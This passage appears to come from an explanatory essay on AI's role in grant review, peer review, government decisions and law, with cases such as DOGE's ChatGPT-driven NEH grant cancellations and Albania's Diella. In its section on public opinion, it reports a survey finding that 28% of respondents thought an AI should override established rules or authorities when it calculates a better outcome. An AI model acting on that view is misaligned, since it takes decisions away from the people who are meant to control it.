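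The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, goes further by using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to score proposals before any expert reads them. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), the lowest-scoring proposals go to two human experts for a quick review. If both experts also judge a proposal weak, the foundation rejects it. Otherwise, it gets a full review from three experts. The software is a decision aid because it can't reject a proposal alone, but its scores determine which applicants face the extra screening.

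This safeguard works well only if the experts make up their own minds. Suppose the software wrongly gives low scores to 100 of 1,000 good proposals, and each expert has a 20% chance of making the same mistake. The foundation loses four good proposals (100 × 0.2 × 0.2). But experts who know how the process works also know that the software gave these proposals low scores. If knowing this makes each expert 60% likely to make the same mistake, the foundation loses 36 (100 × 0.6 × 0.6).

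*Recall, Risk, and Governance* argues that overall accuracy is a poor test of software that screens funding proposals, because some errors do more harm than others. A weak proposal that gets through wastes some of the reviewers' time, but a good one that the software rejects may never get funded. If only one proposal in ten deserved money, a program that rejected everything would be right 90% of the time.

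### AI reviewers at conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which have to review thousands of papers in a few months. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. It needed over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process.

The organisers also tried an AI reviewer, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then criticised and revised its own draft review. Producing all the reviews took less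 than a day and cost under $1 a paper.

The system only advised. It did not score papers, recommend accepting or rejecting them, or replace any human reviewer. In a survey, 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper, while 55.6% said that it had not. If the 13.8% rate held for two reviewers of every paper, the AI would still have changed about 6,300 opinions.

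Authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was in finding technical errors, where the AI scored 0.67 points higher on a five-point scale. But respondents also thought the AI was more likely to exaggerate minor problems and to make technical errors. Almost half the reviewers and committee members said it had missed something a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The people who ran the pilot also evaluated it.

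Other conferences have received AI-written reviews without asking for them. Graham Neubig, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). He asked for help on social media, and Pangram, which sells AI-text detection software, scanned all the conference's reviews. It classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found signs of AI use in over half. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random and each paper had four reviews, about 61% of papers would have received at least one (1 − 0.79⁴).

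Pangram has a commercial interest in finding AI text, but it tested its software on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It reports that the software did not mistake any of them for fully AI-generated text. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) says the software classified nearly all of them as fully human. This is good evidence that the software does not raise many false alarms, though people's writing may have changed since 2022.

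The scan can't show whether the reviewer or a chatbot judged a paper. A reviewer may have read the paper closely, reached a verdict and asked a chatbot to write it up, or may have uploaded the paper and copied out whatever opinion came back. In the second case, the software had a reviewer's influence without the conference ever having agreed to it. *The AI Review Lottery*, an earlier study cited in *Beyond Final Decisions* (2026), found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates.

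ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI to polish their text but prohibited falsified content. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* reports that each reviewer had an average of five papers to review in two weeks, which a senior organiser called much more than in the past. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that after the scan, the conference said senior committee members would look at problematic cases and encouraged authors to report very bad reviews in confidence. Both measures rely on the same overworked people to check one another.

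The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, was stricter. In June 2023 it barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write their critiques. Its main concern was confidentiality, because a reviewer who pastes an unpublished idea into a chatbot can't be sure where it will end up. That concern would apply much less to a system the NIH ran on its own computers, so the ban doesn't permanently commit the agency to human judgement.

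Overload explains these changes better than fear of blame does. Reviewers are usually anonymous and unpaid, so a bad decision poses little risk to them, and they benefit a lot from finishing sooner. Their institutions can keep formal authority over every paper and grant while reviewers hand the actual judging to computers one file at a time.

### The cancelled humanities grants

A government can also use AI to push a scholarly institution aside. In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used unusually detailed court records to reconstruct how officials chose which grants to cancel.

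The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) normally sends proposals to panels of experts. Its staff then make recommendations, and a council made up of the NEH's chair and 26 private citizens reviews them before the chair decides. Chairs have followed the council more than 90% of the time, so in practice the experts had much of the authority.

In March 2025 Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked on grants or in government before. Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated grants by how closely they related to DEI. Fox took grants that the staff had marked as unrelated and pasted a short description of each into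 ChatGPT. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to answer yes or no with a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a project to publish the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that another museum lost a grant for its heating and air conditioning after ChatGPT flagged it. The wording of the question probably contributed to these answers, since almost any humanities project relates in some way to somebody's culture or history.

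Officially, ChatGPT only advised. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with one. If ChatGPT answered that a grant was related to DEI, that was therefore enough to get it cancelled. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and McMahon counts 1,057 that it had identified as related to DEI. It cancelled the remaining 420 or so for other reasons, such as having been awarded under President Biden, so a negative answer did not save a grant. If ChatGPT had been deciding, its negative answers would have counted too. DOGE wanted to cancel nearly everything and used the software to produce reasons quickly.

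Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, had formal authority but almost no influence. He did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. In an email, he asked DOGE to spare the grants whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent out the cancellation letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

When scholars and writers sued, the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this argument in May 2026. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" because DOGE had selected it, written the question and adopted the answers. In her view, DOGE had violated the Constitution and had no legal power to cancel the grants. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, she ordered the government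 to withdraw the letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately.

The NEH did not choose this handover, so the case is weak evidence of what scholars would do with their own decisions, but it shows how AI can weaken their position. Expert review protects a funding body partly because it is slow and hard to imitate. In three weeks, two people without expertise could hardly have written a separate reason for cancelling each of a thousand grants, but with ChatGPT they could produce something that looked like a review.

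### "Following the science"

Scientists can also lend their authority to a political decision. In the spring of 2020, British ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science" on Covid-19. They said so in early March, while they kept schools open, and again later that month, when they closed them.

The best-known piece of science was an epidemic model from Imperial College London. On 16 March, Neil Ferguson and his colleagues published its forecasts for several policies. They forecast that about half a million people in Britain would die if nobody did anything. Isolating the sick and protecting older people might halve the deaths, but hospitals would still run out of intensive care beds. Much stricter limits on social contact could keep the number of patients within what hospitals could treat, though the country might need those limits on and off until there was a vaccine. The government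 announced a lockdown a week later. It also had advice from other modelling groups, so it is hard to say how much this report influenced the decision.

The model only compared policies, and as with the northern and southern health budgets, a forecast could not settle which one to adopt. Ferguson's team recommended suppressing the epidemic, which they called the only viable strategy at the time, but they wrote that they had not considered the ethical or economic implications. Their recommendation depended on the premise that the country must not let its hospitals be overwhelmed. Because nearly everyone agreed with this, it was easy to overlook that it was a value judgement and had not come from the computer.

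A model's comparison of policies can be presented to the public as a decision. Suppose a model forecasts 20,000 deaths with five months of school closures and 30,000 with two months. An adviser thinks 30,000 deaths is unacceptable and leaves that option out of the summary. The minister sees only the five-month policy and announces that the science requires it, so parents who would have preferred two months don't learn that it was an option. Every number is correct, but the adviser has decided how much schooling the country should give up to prevent 10,000 deaths.

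The phrase helped ministers share responsibility with their advisers, much as other leaders have tried to share it with an algorithm. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the public inquiry in 2023 that he and the government's chief scientific adviser had welcomed the phrase at first, but soon found it a millstone around their necks. Scientists gain influence when politicians claim to be obeying them, but they may also get the blame for choices they had no mandate to make.

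### Should a computer judge research at all?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought some judgements should stay with people however good computers became. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it, and that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that whether a computer can do something is a separate question from whether it should. He thought a computer might reach correct decisions as a judge or a psychiatrist, but on grounds no human being should accept, because it had never lived a human life.

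Weizenbaum was willing to assume that the computer would get the answer right, so better test results can't refute this objection, though they can help to show where it applies. Checking a proof for mistakes takes little life experience, and the AAAI survey suggests that AI is already useful for this. Deciding whether a history of Native American boarding schools deserves public money involves a view about what a country should remember. Most research funding decisions fall between these two. A panel that compares a cancer trial with a malaria trial needs technical knowledge and also has to decide whose illness to treat first.

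The usual reply is that human reviewers are a poor standard. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which the correlation between reviewers' scores was only 0.2 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). If scores follow a bell curve, two such reviewers who each pick the best 20 of 100 proposals will have about six choices in common, compared with about four if they pick at random.

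Adding reviewers makes panels more consistent, but slowly. With the same level of agreement between individuals, the average scores of two separate three-person panels would have a correlation of about 0.43. Raising it to 0.8 would take 16 reviewers on each panel, and funders already struggle to find three. Applicants who lose under this system have often lost through bad luck rather than wise human judgment.

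Human reviewers can be biased as well as inconsistent. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed that reviewers for the Swedish Medical Research Council had given women lower scores than equally productive men. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* tests how closely language models' ratings of applications from the same competition match the experts' scores. A model that reproduced the reviewers' bias would do better on this test than one that was fair to women, though some agreement with experts seems necessary before a funder could trust a model.

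A computer's consistency also has a drawback when many institutions use the same one. Suppose an unusual but excellent idea has a 30% chance of impressing any given panel, and its author applies to five funders. If the panels judge independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If all five funders screen applications with the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is still 30%. Disagreement between reviewers is unfair to individual applicants, but it gives a good idea several chances to be recognized.

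The reply is therefore a stronger argument against complacency about human review than against Weizenbaum. Poor agreement between reviewers doesn't show that a computer should judge instead, because many proposals may simply be too close to rank. Some funders, including the British Academy, have dealt with this by drawing lots among applications that reviewers consider equally good. A lottery is as cheap as a language model, treats tied applicants equally, and makes it clear that the result isn't a judgement of their work.

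## Would citizens and the law allow it?

Voters or judges could stop a leader who wanted to hand decisions to a computer, but surveys suggest that many voters wouldn't try. In the best-known survey, half of Europeans said they would give some seats in parliament to an algorithm. But answers vary widely with the question, and few people have voted for AI-themed candidates. Courts and legislators in Europe and the United States have restricted some automated decisions, but officials can often stay within the rules by signing whatever the computer recommends.

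### What people say they want

IE University in Spain polled 2,500 European adults in January 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). One in four favoured "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country" (Rubio and Lastra, *European Tech Insights 2019*, 2019). The World Economic Forum described them as wanting AI to decide "instead of politicians", which is a stronger claim, because a government can let AI make some important decisions without removing anyone from office.

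IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021 (Part II)* (2021) surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States in January 2021. It asked what they thought of having fewer members in their national parliament and letting an algorithm fill the vacated seats. In Europe, 51% were in favour, from 31% in the UK to 66% in Spain. Support was 75% in China and 40% in the United States. Only 16% of Europeans were strongly in favour, while 35% were somewhat in favour. IE University announced that one in two Europeans wanted to "replace national MPs with robots", but the question proposed replacing only some MPs.

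The question also made it easy to say yes. It combined the algorithm with a cut in the number of politicians, which many people would support on its own. In Italy, 59% supported the survey's proposal, but four months earlier about 70% of voters had approved cutting parliament by more than a third. The question also described the algorithm as using people's data to "maximise your interests", which assumes that it would work. Respondents could not answer "I don't know". When the same survey allowed this answer to a question about whether Europe should side with the United States or China, 41% of Europeans chose it.

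Results from later IE University surveys show how much depends on the proposal.

| Date | What Europeans considered | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | AI making important decisions about running the country | 25% |
| January 2021 | An algorithm holding some seats in parliament | 51% |
| January 2021 | AI, not a person, approving their welfare payments | 30% |
| 2024 | AI deciding on welfare fully automatically | 12% |
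| 2024 | AI deciding on welfare, with or without human supervision | 59% |
| 2024 | An AI app voting for them | 21% |
| October 2025 | A flawless AI boss instead of a human who makes mistakes | 10% |

Support for using AI to decide on welfare was therefore 12%, 30% or 59%. The countries surveyed changed slightly between 2021 and 2024, but the wording of the question probably accounts for most of the difference. In 2021 people had to choose between AI and a human. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), a survey of 3,006 adults in ten countries, added the option of AI with some human supervision, and 46% chose it. Many people who would reject an automated decision seem willing to accept a decision aid.

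Citizens also care about what the decision is. In 2024, 79% accepted AI, with or without supervision, for matching job seekers with vacancies, and 65% for processing tax returns, but only 36% for deciding who gets parole. After answering these questions, 86.5% said that governments should get citizens' approval before using AI in such services. Yet 61% either thought their government did not already use AI to deliver services or did not know whether it did. Many citizens would therefore have no chance to object before a system was running.

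In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025*, a survey of 3,010 adults, about 90% chose a fallible human boss over a flawless AI one. This preference may not apply as strongly to government, since people may value an employer's sympathy more than a tax inspector's. But the result suggests that proving a computer makes fewer mistakes might not be enough to make people want it in charge.

### Disliking politicians

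In IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, Diego Rubio, who directed the 2019 survey, linked its results to growing mistrust of governments and politicians. Oscar Jonsson, a lead researcher on the university's 2021 survey, attributed its results to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy as a form of governance", NBC Washington reports.

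But disillusioned voters may just want better politicians. Suppose 40 of 100 voters are content with their present politicians. Another 45 would prefer honest politicians first, a machine second and the present politicians last. The other 15 would like a machine best. If a pollster offers only the present politicians or a machine, 60 choose the machine. If honest politicians are also an option, only 15 do. Europeans in the 2021 survey said that ending corruption would do the most to improve their belief in democracy, followed by improving welfare. The same people were much more willing to give an algorithm seats in parliament than to let AI approve their own welfare payments. Some of the 51% were probably judging parliament more than algorithms.

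The Collective Intelligence Project, which collects public opinion on AI, has found similar gaps in its Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, but only 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than those representatives. These answers can be consistent, because someone can trust a chatbot to explain a tax form honestly without wanting it to set the tax. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

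The 37% figure has been stable. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, from Tech and Social Cohesion, reports nearly 38% for the fourth round, which had 1,052 participants in 68 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project reports 36.6% for the ninth, which had 1,103 in 69 countries. Each round averaged about 16 people per country, so the surveys can't show what any one electorate thinks. The project's review of the year also gives 58% for the question about better decisions. The project may have asked about "local" representatives in a different round, or someone may have confused the two results.

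People also distinguish between a chatbot and the company behind it. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 36.9% of participants distrusted AI companies and 15.5% distrusted chatbots. If a government bought a system from one of these companies, some of the public's distrust of both the company and the government might extend to the system.

In 2025 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six good outcomes, such as lower costs and fair treatment. Its report *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) found that the most common answer, given by 35%, was none of the six. About 43% expected services better suited to their needs, but only 35% expected fair treatment. People were split on whether humans would keep the final say in critical areas, with 37% confident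 and 36% not.

The OECD also found that people who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI. One might expect the opposite if distrust of politicians mainly made people want machines. The two results are compatible, because a person could want a machine to replace politicians and still distrust one that politicians controlled. A leader can offer only a machine that politicians control, so the voters most disillusioned with her are likely to be the hardest to win over with it.

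### More trust, less control

People can welcome what AI does for a government while disliking its effect on their own influence. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) measured both reactions in an experiment with 1,198 people in the UK. Each participant read three short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and the risk assessments used in bail decisions. For each task, they read one of five versions, chosen at random. In one, people did the work. In another, AI did routine parts of it and brought practical benefits. The other three described the same benefits but added a drawback: the government would come to depend on AI and lose its own expertise, people would find it hard to challenge a decision, or nobody could see how the AI reached it.

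Reading only about the benefits raised participants' trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 points. But it also strengthened their sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, as measured by their agreement with statements such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

When the description added a drawback, trust fell below its level for human officials. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4, whichever drawback people read about. The share of people above the scale's midpoint rose from 45% to 82% when they read about dependence on AI. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

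Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government adopts AI because it works, uses it more widely, and loses public support as people notice they can't easily question or reverse its decisions. But the experiment did not follow anyone over time, so it shows only how people react when a researcher describes these problems to them.

Some of the results also follow closely from what participants had just read. One of the two questions about trust asked whether the government could make "quick and good decisions", right after a description of AI making government work better. No version described human officials as slow to explain themselves or hard to challenge, although they can be both. A fairer comparison might have shown that people dislike decisions that are poorly explained or hard to challenge, whoever makes them. The small loss of control in the version that mentioned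 only benefits holds up best against these objections, because participants who read it saw no warning about drawbacks.

These reactions give a leader an incentive to advertise faster service and say little about dependence. She would gain trust at first, and most citizens might not discover the drawbacks until something went wrong, as in the Robodebt and Dutch childcare benefits scandals.

### AI on the ballot

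Voters have occasionally been able to vote for something like an AI politician. In April 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo. His posters showed a robot, and he promised to let AI guide the city's policies. His supporters argued that a machine would be free of politicians' biases and personal failings. He won about 4,000 votes, roughly 9%, and came last of three candidates.

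In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion with an AI avatar called AI Steve. Residents could discuss policy with it at any hour, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament as local people instructed him through it. He received 179 votes, about 0.3% of the total. In a survey three years earlier, 31% of British respondents favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, though only 4% did so strongly.

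The comparison is rough because the proposals were different. The law required a human candidate in both places, so a voter who wanted to be governed by a computer had to trust a little-known man to obey it. A vote for Endacott could also seem wasted, since only one candidate could win and he was unlikely to. The race in Tama was more favorable to Matsuda, because voters who disliked the sitting mayor could choose only between him and one other candidate, but more than nine in ten voters still chose someone else.

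These elections measured whether people would demand AI politicians. A government already in office only needs people to tolerate its systems. Low support for AI candidates is good evidence that voters won't push leaders to hand decisions to computers, but only weak evidence that they would stop leaders from doing so.

### What European law restricts

The European Union's main limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. For example, a computer generally may not refuse someone a benefit by itself.

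But the rule has three exceptions. An automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Governments can use the last exception by passing a law. The Netherlands has done so for decisions that a public task requires, unless they involve profiling, which means using personal data to predict or evaluate what someone is like. A computer can therefore work out a Dutch family's child benefit from the children's ages.

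European data protection authorities have said that an official's token signature doesn't stop a decision from being "solely" automated. The official must have the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if welfare officials almost always follow a risk score, the score could count as the decision even when an official signs the letter. The court did not say how often people must follow a score for this to apply.

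The EU's AI Act, by contrast, doesn't ban computers from making most decisions, but imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include many that authorities use to decide who gets public benefits, mark students' work, assess asylum claims or help judges apply the law. Legislators have postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

Article 14 of the Act will require companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. Public authorities that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

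These duties allow an official to disagree with a computer, but she can accept every recommendation and still comply with Article 14, as long as she could have refused. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where rivalry between states puts the most pressure on governments to automate. It generally doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, either. Robodebt's harm came from such a rule, which divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. A similar scheme in Europe would therefore probably fall outside the Act, though Article 22 could still apply to it.

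### A system that people already supervised

A Dutch court ruled against SyRI (System Risk Indication), a government system, even though people made the final decisions. SyRI combined records from several public bodies, on matters such as work, housing, debts and benefits, to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Its reports flagged people for closer review, and officials then decided whether to investigate and what to do. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers had sued the state.

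On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason to use new technology. But the government would not reveal the risk model or its indicators, so neither the judges nor the people affected could check whether the model was accurate or discriminated against poor and immigrant neighbourhoods. The court therefore found that the law did not strike a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion. The government did not appeal.

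The judges examined what SyRI did to people's privacy, so they did not need to settle whether a SyRI report counted as an automated decision under Article 22. Having human officials at the end of the process could not make up for using a secret model. But the ruling does not forbid risk scoring, and a government could try again with a published model, less data and independent checks. A system that used little personal data, such as one that divided a health budget between regions, would hardly raise the same objection.

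### The American debate

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so the debate there has been about the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to make laws. Courts let Congress pass some of this power to an agency only if the statute includes an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Constitution also requires the government to follow fair procedures, or "due process", before it takes away someone's liberty or property, which can include a government benefit.

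The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that neither requirement rules out the responsible use of machine learning. Such software needs a precise mathematical goal, so its instructions are usually clearer than the vague phrases courts accept in statutes. Judges have worried about private businesses using public power for their own profit, but an algorithm has no profit motive. For due process, courts weigh what a person could lose, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. If software makes fewer errors than officials at a lower cost, this test may favour using it.

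A weakness in the argument about clear goals is that somebody has to turn a statutory goal such as "the public interest" into numbers before software can pursue it. As with the northern and southern health budgets, those numbers can settle the main political question. The statute would still contain an intelligible principle, but an engineer would have chosen the policy. Coglianese and Lehr also wrote before chatbots, which can act on loose instructions in ordinary language, such as the question about DEI in the case of the cancelled humanities grants. Judge McMahon's ruling in that case did not forbid officials to consult a chatbot.

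American courts have generally accepted computers that advise. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. A judge who always agreed with the score could meet that condition by citing other reasons each time.

The US Supreme Court accepted an even lighter form of human control in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company helps the federal communications regulator run a telephone subsidy by making the financial projections behind the charge that telephone firms pay. These projections take effect unless the regulator acts within 14 days. The challengers said that the regulator rubber-stamped the figures, but the court upheld the scheme because the regulator kept the final authority. The case did not involve AI, and calculating a charge leaves less room for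 judgement than many government decisions do. By analogy, though, an agency might be able to let software propose decisions that took effect automatically unless an official objected.

### The official who signs everything

None of these rules specifies how much thought an official must give to a decision before signing it. If she signs 400 in a seven-hour day, she has 63 seconds for each, and a court could reasonably conclude that the computer is deciding. If she signs 40, she has more than ten minutes for each but might still approve them all. A court couldn't tell from her record alone whether she had checked all 40 recommendations and found them sound or had checked none. It would learn more by asking whether she had the full file, whether she needed a manager's permission to disagree with the computer, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed.

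Courts can't rule on a government's use of AI until somebody brings a case. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) finds that most countries have bodies to oversee or advise on government AI, but that these bodies focus on guidance rather than enforcement. Few countries have formal transparency standards or public registers of the algorithms they use, so a person who receives a refusal signed by an official may never suspect that software recommended it.

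Laws that require a human signature could even make leaders more willing to hand decisions to computers, because officials tend to make better scapegoats than computers do. If an official must sign every automated recommendation, a leader can always blame her for a bad one, even if she had only a minute to read it. Legislators could reduce this temptation by making ministers publish each system's error rate and answer for it. Courts could examine the whole system, as the judges did with SyRI, instead of asking only whether a person approved the final decision.

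## How far had governments gone by late 2026?

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included an AI system called Diella and promised that Diella would decide every public tender. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) set a two-year target for moving half of its government's work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The United States made no such promise, but its Medicare agency introduced a trial in which companies use AI to review requests for medical treatment. The size of each announcement was a poor guide to how much computers actually decided.

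### Albania's minister for tenders

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. When Prime Minister Edi Rama presented his cabinet that September, he said he would give Diella all decisions on public tenders and that this would make them "100-percent corruption-free" (Dawn, 2025). According to official figures, Diella had by then helped to issue 36,600 digital documents, a much simpler job than comparing bids to build a road. If Rama had kept his promise, Diella would have decided alone on contracts worth billions of euros.

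The government soon scaled back the promise. A week later it showed parliament a recorded speech in which the avatar said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Fortune (2025). El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* quotes Rama as saying that his government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, only the rapid processing of data. In the same statement he again promised tenders completely free of corruption, but if officials keep the final decision, somebody can still bribe them to change it.

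Diella did not become a minister in law either. Two presidential decrees of September 2025 made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to annul these provisions, and it rejected their request in October 2026. The court published its reasons a month later. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges described Diella as a platform for processing tender data faster, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains that the majority decided the court lacked jurisdiction on the grounds the MPs had chosen, so the court did not find the appointment constitutional.

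The judges also said more generally that public powers come from the constitution and the law, and that an official can't create, extend, transfer or replace them by using a technological tool. Responsibility for anything done through AI stays with the official who holds the legal power, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). Institutions must also supervise their systems and be able to suspend one if someone may have manipulated its data. An Albanian official could therefore let software recommend a winning bid, but she would still be responsible for the contract.

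For more than a year, the question of what Diella could lawfully decide hardly arose, because the system was still being developed. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 it was technically still a chatbot. An IT expert told Shehu there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In September, the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was "still in development", and officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications, according to *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (ABC Color, 2026).

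The same month, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said she aimed to bring AI into public procurement by autumn 2027. She wanted to automate the process, cut costs, and make public services better and more transparent, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's Media and Information Agency. Her target date was two years after Rama told the public that an AI minister would award the contracts.

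### What the new Albanian system would do

In November 2026 Rama presented a new model for public purchasing and said his government was ready to start building the electronic system behind it. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology would support every stage, but people would still make the decisions. The software would assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect certificates from one office after another. AI would also analyse risks and help to write tender documents, calculate budgets and evaluate bids.

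This describes a decision aid, which is far less than Rama first promised. He acknowledged part of the change. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", people would be able to check the whole process by hand. He expected losing bidders to want to inspect every page until they trusted the results. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella on particular procurement procedures.

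But in the same month Rama said he was aiming for procurement conducted entirely through AI, according to 24 Orë's *Rama*. The two statements are compatible if software carries out every step and an official signs the result. The official would keep formal authority over the contract, but would have real authority only if she could tell when the software had picked the wrong company.

AI help with writing tender documents could matter more than AI help with evaluating bids. Suppose a hospital wants ten ambulances and five companies could supply them. An official adds a requirement that the supplier must already have a repair depot within five kilometres of the hospital, and only one company has one. Even software that evaluates the bids fairly will choose that company, because the requirement had already ruled out the other four. If AI drafts the requirements instead, whoever instructs it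 can settle the result in the same way. To prevent this, the system would have to record who asked for each requirement and why, and somebody outside the hospital would have to read the record.

### The agency behind Diella

Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Albanian prosecutors took action against eight people, including the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed and runs Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, reports that by August 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure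 of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash. Prosecutors had brought preliminary charges, but nobody had been indicted.

These accusations are unproven and do not directly concern Diella, whose development was not among the suspect tenders. ABC Color reported in September that there was no sign of anyone using the platform itself for wrongdoing. The case still bears on Rama's argument. He says Albania is "a country of cousins", where fully fair dealings are difficult because everyone knows somebody, and that technology has no friends and accepts no invitations to coffee. That may be true of the software, but the people who choose its data, maintain it and decide who can alter it have personal ties like everyone else.

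If the accusations are right, they also involve conduct that software reading bids would probably miss. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. A program might notice that he had withdrawn them all at once, but the electronic file wouldn't show that he had been threatened, so a human investigator would have to find out why.

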